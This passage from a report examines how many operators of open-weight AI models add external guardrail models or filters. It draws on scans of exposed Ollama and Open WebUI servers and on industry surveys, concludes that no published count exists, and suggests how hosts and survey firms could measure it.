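Many of the scanned machines list their installed models, so researchers could estimate guard use by counting how many have Llama Guard or another guard alongside a main model. SentinelLABS does not report this count. The estimate would be rough because an operator might have installed a guard without connecting it, or might run it on a different machine.

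Strangers also can't always use an "exposed" machine. Hou and colleagues searched for 15 popular programs in April 2025 and found 320,102 public services, including 155,423 running Ollama. About 14% of the Ollama services returned their software version, but only 300 of the 155,423, or 0.19%, responded to a chat request. Some of the rest may have had no model ready, and others may have had protection that the researchers couldn't identify.

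Open WebUI, whose users can install filters with a click, was even harder to examine. Only seven of its 37,242 public installations responded to the researchers' requests. That lack of response is good for security, but it also hides any filters from researchers.

### No direct count of guardrails

In its 2024 survey, which Spisak and colleagues wrote up, the AI Alliance asked member organisations about their safety tools. Respondents mentioned IBM's guard model Granite Guardian, the products Citadel Lens and LibrAI, and tools they had built themselves. On average they rated the importance of safety at about 8 out of 10, and two-thirds had not come across a use of AI that they considered too risky to deploy.

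At least some of these organisations were using guards, but the survey doesn't show how common guards are among people who run open-weight models. The respondents all belonged to a group that promotes open AI, and about half were from large companies. The most popular models were OpenAI's closed GPT models and Meta's open Llama models, so respondents who used a filter may have used it with either. The survey also predates gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard.

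Two more recent surveys also don't separate open from closed models. AlbanyCEO's *Cybersecurity Insiders Warns AI Adoption Is Outpacing Governance in New 2025 Report* (2025) reports that 23% of organisations had no controls on prompts or outputs. Georgian's *the governance gap* surveyed 252 technical decision makers and found that most used around three AI guardrails on average. The most common, at 75%, was having a person approve the AI's actions. Only 29% used "policy-as-code", which is software that automatically enforces written rules. Georgian's definition of a guardrail is clearly broader than a filter.

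The closest to direct evidence on whether operators use guardrails is McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, which lists guardrails, outside evaluations of models and stronger information security among the safeguards that organisations use with open-source AI tools. This confirms that some organisations put guardrails around open models, but not how many.

No published study appears to count how many open-weight deployments have an external guardrail, so claims that most operators add one, or that hardly any do, are guesses.

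Some companies could get part of the answer fairly easily. Hosts such as Cloudflare and Fireworks AI could publish the share of their open-model customers who have a filter switched on. SlashData could ask developers with an open model in production whether a separate program checks its inputs or outputs. It should also ask when they last tested that program with a message it was supposed to block, and whether it blocked it. People who run a model privately on a laptop would still be hard to count, but a missing guardrail usually matters least when nobody else uses the model.
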